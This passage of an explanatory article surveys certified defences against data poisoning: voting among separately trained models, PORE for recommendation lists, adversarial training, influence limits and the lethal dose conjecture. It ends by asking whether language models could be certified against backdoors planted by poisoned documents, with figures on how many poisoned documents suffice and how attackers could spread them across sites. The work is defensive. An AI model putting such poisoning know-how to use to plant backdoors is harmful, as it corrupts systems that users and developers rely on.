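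| Images | Training images | Parts | Certified changes | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of a single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Objects | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Objects | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

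With k models, the certificate can't exceed k/2, so a large certificate requires many parts, but more parts leave each model with less data. Digits are easy enough to classify that models trained on about 20 images each can still vote usefully. With the object images, going from 50 parts to 250 made the models so much worse that the certificate shrank too. Ordinary classifiers trained on all 50,000 object images commonly get more than 90% right, so an accuracy of 70% is a lot to give up for protection against nine images.

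Robust training loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn visual features from the full set of images, and the developer divides only the labels among them. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on the object images with an accuracy of 89.0%. It would suit a firm that takes its own photographs and hires outsiders to label them, but not one that collects both images and labels from strangers.

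### PORE and the recommendation list

PORE, a method by Jia and colleagues, guarantees part of a recommendation list against fake users. Instead of dividing the data into fixed parts, it picks s users at random, trains a recommender on their ratings alone, and repeats this thousands of times. By default, each recommender produces one recommendation for every user in its sample. A user's final list contains the items recommended to that user most often. Because PORE samples whole users, a fake account that rates every film is no more likely to enter a sample than one that rates a single film.

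A small sample has a good chance of containing no fake users. If a platform has n genuine users and e fake ones, the share of a genuine user's samples without any fakes is

q ≈ (1 − s/n)^e

In the main tests on MovieLens 1M, a set of about a million film ratings, n was 6,040 and s was 500. One fake user would appear in about 8% of a genuine user's samples. With ten fake users, about 58% of those samples would contain at least one.

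The proof assumes the worst, which is that the attacker controls every recommender with a fake user in its sample. In its simplest form, it guarantees that item A stays ahead of item B if

q p_A > q p_B + (1 − q)

where p_A and p_B are the shares of the user's recommenders that name each item when there is no attack. With one fake user, A needs a lead of about 9 percentage points. With ten, this condition is impossible to meet. Jia and colleagues get further by using the fact that each false vote can raise only one item. To clear a list of ten, the attacker has to raise ten other items and divide the false votes among them.

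The calculation gives r, the minimum number of items that will stay on the list. Jia and colleagues also apply it to films a user is known to like, which guarantees a minimum share of good recommendations under attack. On a larger set of 10 million ratings, a guarantee adapted from an earlier method for classifiers fell to zero with a single fake user, while PORE still guaranteed some correct recommendations.

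PORE reduces accuracy only slightly when nobody attacks. The table shows precision, the share of the ten recommended films that appear in the user's held-back ratings. One of the two recommenders compares items by their ratings, and the other, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), learns to rank items for each user.

| Ratings | Recommender | Ordinary training | With PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Item comparison | 33.1% | 33.3% |
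| 100,000 | BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 1 million | Item comparison | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| 1 million | BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

The largest loss of precision was less than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues used larger samples here than in most of their attack calculations, although they report similar accuracy for other sample sizes.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The default setup for MovieLens 1M used 100,000 recommenders, each trained on a sample of 500 users, which gave each user about 8,300 votes. With samples of the same size, a service with a million users would need about 17 million recommenders to give each user as many votes. Larger samples would reduce that number, but each sample would be more likely to contain a fake user.

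PORE's guarantee also doesn't rule out promotion attacks, which sellers have the most reason to try. If it certifies seven of the ten items on a list, an attacker might still get a blender into one of the other three places. Jia and colleagues leave promotion attacks to future work, which would need to prove an upper limit on how many genuine users see the promoted item. They also calculate r from a clean table of ratings, which a platform already under attack may not have.

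### Adversarial training without a certificate

Fake ratings do their damage by shifting the lists of numbers that describe users and items. Adversarial training prepares a recommender for such shifts. At each step, it finds the small shift Δ that would increase the prediction error L the most, and then adjusts the numbers Θ to reduce

L(Θ) + λ L(Θ + Δ), where the size of Δ is at most ε

The weight λ sets how much the shifted version counts. The recommender learns to predict well even when its numbers are slightly wrong, without needing attack examples.

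Similar training tends to make image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, but in recommenders it often improves ordinary performance. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this improvement using a simplified system with a single item and ratings of +1 or −1. They proved that, if ε is small enough, adversarial training gives a lower error than ordinary training after the same number of rounds, with or without fake users. This comparison may favour adversarial training, because the extra term also makes each training step larger, and an ordinary recommender might catch up if it trained for longer.

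Zhang and colleagues' analysis also suggested that users described by larger numbers can tolerate a larger ε, so they built a version that sets ε separately for each user. They report that this version improved the recommender's average performance by 13.84% and reduced the average success of attacks by 44.92% compared with the best competing defence.

These results apply to the attacks in the experiments. The theorem compares two ways of training a simplified system, but doesn't establish how many fake accounts a real one can withstand. That would require a proof that a given number of fake accounts can't change the recommender's numbers by more than ε. Without such a limit, an attacker who knows about the defence may find fake ratings that get past it.

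### What honest users lose when a system limits influence

A platform could also make new accounts earn their influence. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm that does this, called the Influence Limiter. When someone rates a film, the system's prediction for another user, whom they call the target, changes slightly. Once the target has watched and rated the film, the system can tell whether that change made its prediction better or worse. It then limits every account so that

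harm so far ≤ help so far + c/n

where n is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate. No account can do more than c/n of net harm, so n fake accounts can't do more than c between them.

The limit covers net damage across all items. A seller could rate a hundred films accurately, then use the influence it gained to give its own product one false rating. Recommendations overall would be no worse than without the seller's account, but the false rating would still promote the product. Resnick and Sami also count only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, so the algorithm doesn't penalise a rating that causes errors later, when other ratings arrive.

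The cost falls on honest newcomers, whose ratings have little influence until they have a record. In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), Resnick and Sami proved that no algorithm can avoid this. Any recommender with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information from each genuine user in proportion to

log(n/c)

The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. Some will be right several times in a row by luck. No algorithm can reliably distinguish these accounts from well-informed users until it has many of their ratings, so it has to limit the influence of both until then.

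Because the logarithm grows slowly, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only doubles the loss per user if c is 1. The loss is a total over all of a user's ratings, so it matters little for someone who rates thousands of films, but the system may end up ignoring someone who rates only five. If attackers can open unlimited accounts, a robust recommender has to ignore every user's ratings. A platform that makes accounts expensive to open can plan for fewer fake ones and use more of what its honest users report.

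Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, start from the share of false data instead of the number of accounts. Their main result covers recommenders whose predictions are a weighted mixture of what they would learn from the honest data and from the false data. As a user rates more products, the weights shift towards whichever part predicts that user better. If a share r of the data is false, the honest part starts with a weight of 1 − r. For any sequence of ratings that a user might give, the mixture therefore assigns a probability of at least

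(1 − r) × the probability from honest data alone

Taking logarithms and averaging over the user's first n ratings gives

average distortion ≤ (1/n) ln( 1/(1 − r) )

where distortion measures how far the predicted probabilities differ from those that honest data would give. Van Roy and Yan calculate that if 10% of ratings are false, a system that would otherwise be right 80% of the time can stay right 75% of the time by requiring each new user to rate 21 products first. By the same formula, it would take about 139 ratings if half of the data were false.

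This bound is also an average, so predictions for one promoted product could change by much more. It doesn't hold in general for nearest-neighbour recommenders, which keep using whichever past users look similar to the current one. When Van Roy and Yan added false ratings to data from Netflix, the distortion in a nearest-neighbour system far exceeded the bound, while distortion in two systems of the kind they recommend stayed below it.

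### The lethal dose conjecture

The Influence Limiter result concerns recommenders. For learning methods in general, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most efficient method needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, then no method trained on N examples can withstand more than about N/n false ones.

The reasoning starts with two possible worlds that call for different answers. Suppose that data from the two worlds differ in only a share δ of records. A learner comes across a telling record about once in every 1/δ, so it needs roughly that many examples to work out which world it is in:

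n ≈ 1/δ

An attacker can make a training set of N records from one world look like a set from the other by changing about

δN ≈ N/n

of them. The learner then has exactly the kind of data it would have in the other world, so no method can recover the right answer.

Wang and colleagues prove both halves of this argument for pairs of worlds, and the full relationship for three idealised tasks. In one of these tasks, the learner has to memorise a separate label for each input, because nothing about one input helps it predict another. A shop's reviews come close to this if they describe faults that only one product has. If a million reviews are spread evenly over 100,000 products, each product has ten, and an attacker who can alter about ten reviews can decide what any method learns about one product. Better training can't prevent this, because the product has so few honest reviews to learn from.

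The conjecture has no general proof, and "about N/n" allows for a constant factor. The conjecture also assumes that the attacker can remove honest records as well as add false ones, which outsiders usually can't do.

If the conjecture is right, voting among separately trained models is close to the best possible defence. Splitting N training examples into parts of n gives the developer N/n models, and the certificate grows with the number of models. The developer could then improve the certificate with a method that learns from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this by also training on altered copies of each image. To match the earlier accuracy, their models needed only half as much data for objects and between a quarter and a third as much for traffic signs. At similar accuracy, the certificates roughly doubled for objects and more than tripled for traffic signs.

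### Could a language model have such a certificate?

In principle, k language models could vote on each token of an answer. The certificate for the whole answer would be the smallest certificate among its tokens. A close vote between "good" and "great" could reduce the answer's certificate to zero, even though either word would do. Voting works better for a choice from a short list, such as which of two kettles to recommend or whether to run a command.

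The certificates for image classifiers can't be compared directly with the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Nine images are far fewer than 250 documents, but they make up 0.018% of the object dataset, over 100 times the poisoned share of the largest model's training text in those experiments. The digit certificates of 448 and 509 exceed 250, but only because a model can learn digits from very few examples.

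A certificate of 250 requires a lead of 500 votes, so at least 500 models must all agree. Dividing the largest model's 260 billion tokens among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion in the original. Running all the small models would take about as much compute as running the original, but each would be far less capable, and combining their votes wouldn't add knowledge that none of them has.

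More text could strengthen the certificate if the developer used it to train more models instead of a better one. If a billion tokens were enough to train a model for some narrow task, a corpus of 260 billion would be enough for 260 models and a certificate of up to 130 documents. Ten trillion tokens would be enough for 10,000 models and a certificate of up to 5,000. Souly and colleagues found no such benefit from larger corpora because each of their models trained on its whole corpus. But developers mostly collect more text to make a single model more capable. If a model needs nearly all the available text to be good enough to sell, N/n, the number of models the text can support, is close to one, and a certificate would cover almost no documents.

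Voting is more practical in fine-tuning, because every model can start from the same pre-trained one and the developer has to divide only the fine-tuning examples. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor needed up to 90 poisoned examples to work reliably. Guaranteeing an answer against 90 poisoned examples requires a lead of 180 votes. A developer with 100,000 examples could train 200 models on 500 each, and would have that guarantee whenever at least 190 of them agreed. Each answer would require running all 200 models, and the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor in the shared pre-trained model could affect every vote.

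Further training on clean text costs much less and can weaken a backdoor, but it doesn't provide a certificate. Filtering can reduce the number of false records that the vote has to withstand, though some filters would invalidate the proof. If a filter compares pages with one another, adding one false page may change which genuine pages it removes, and so change many parts at once. Deleting near-duplicate pages causes the same problem. A filter avoids it by checking each page separately, using rules fixed in advance.

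A developer could also count websites instead of pages. If all the pages from one site go to the same part, a firm that publishes 250 false reviews on its own site can influence only one model. The firm could still reach many of the models by posting the reviews as comments on 250 other sites, or by registering 250 sites and publishing them there.
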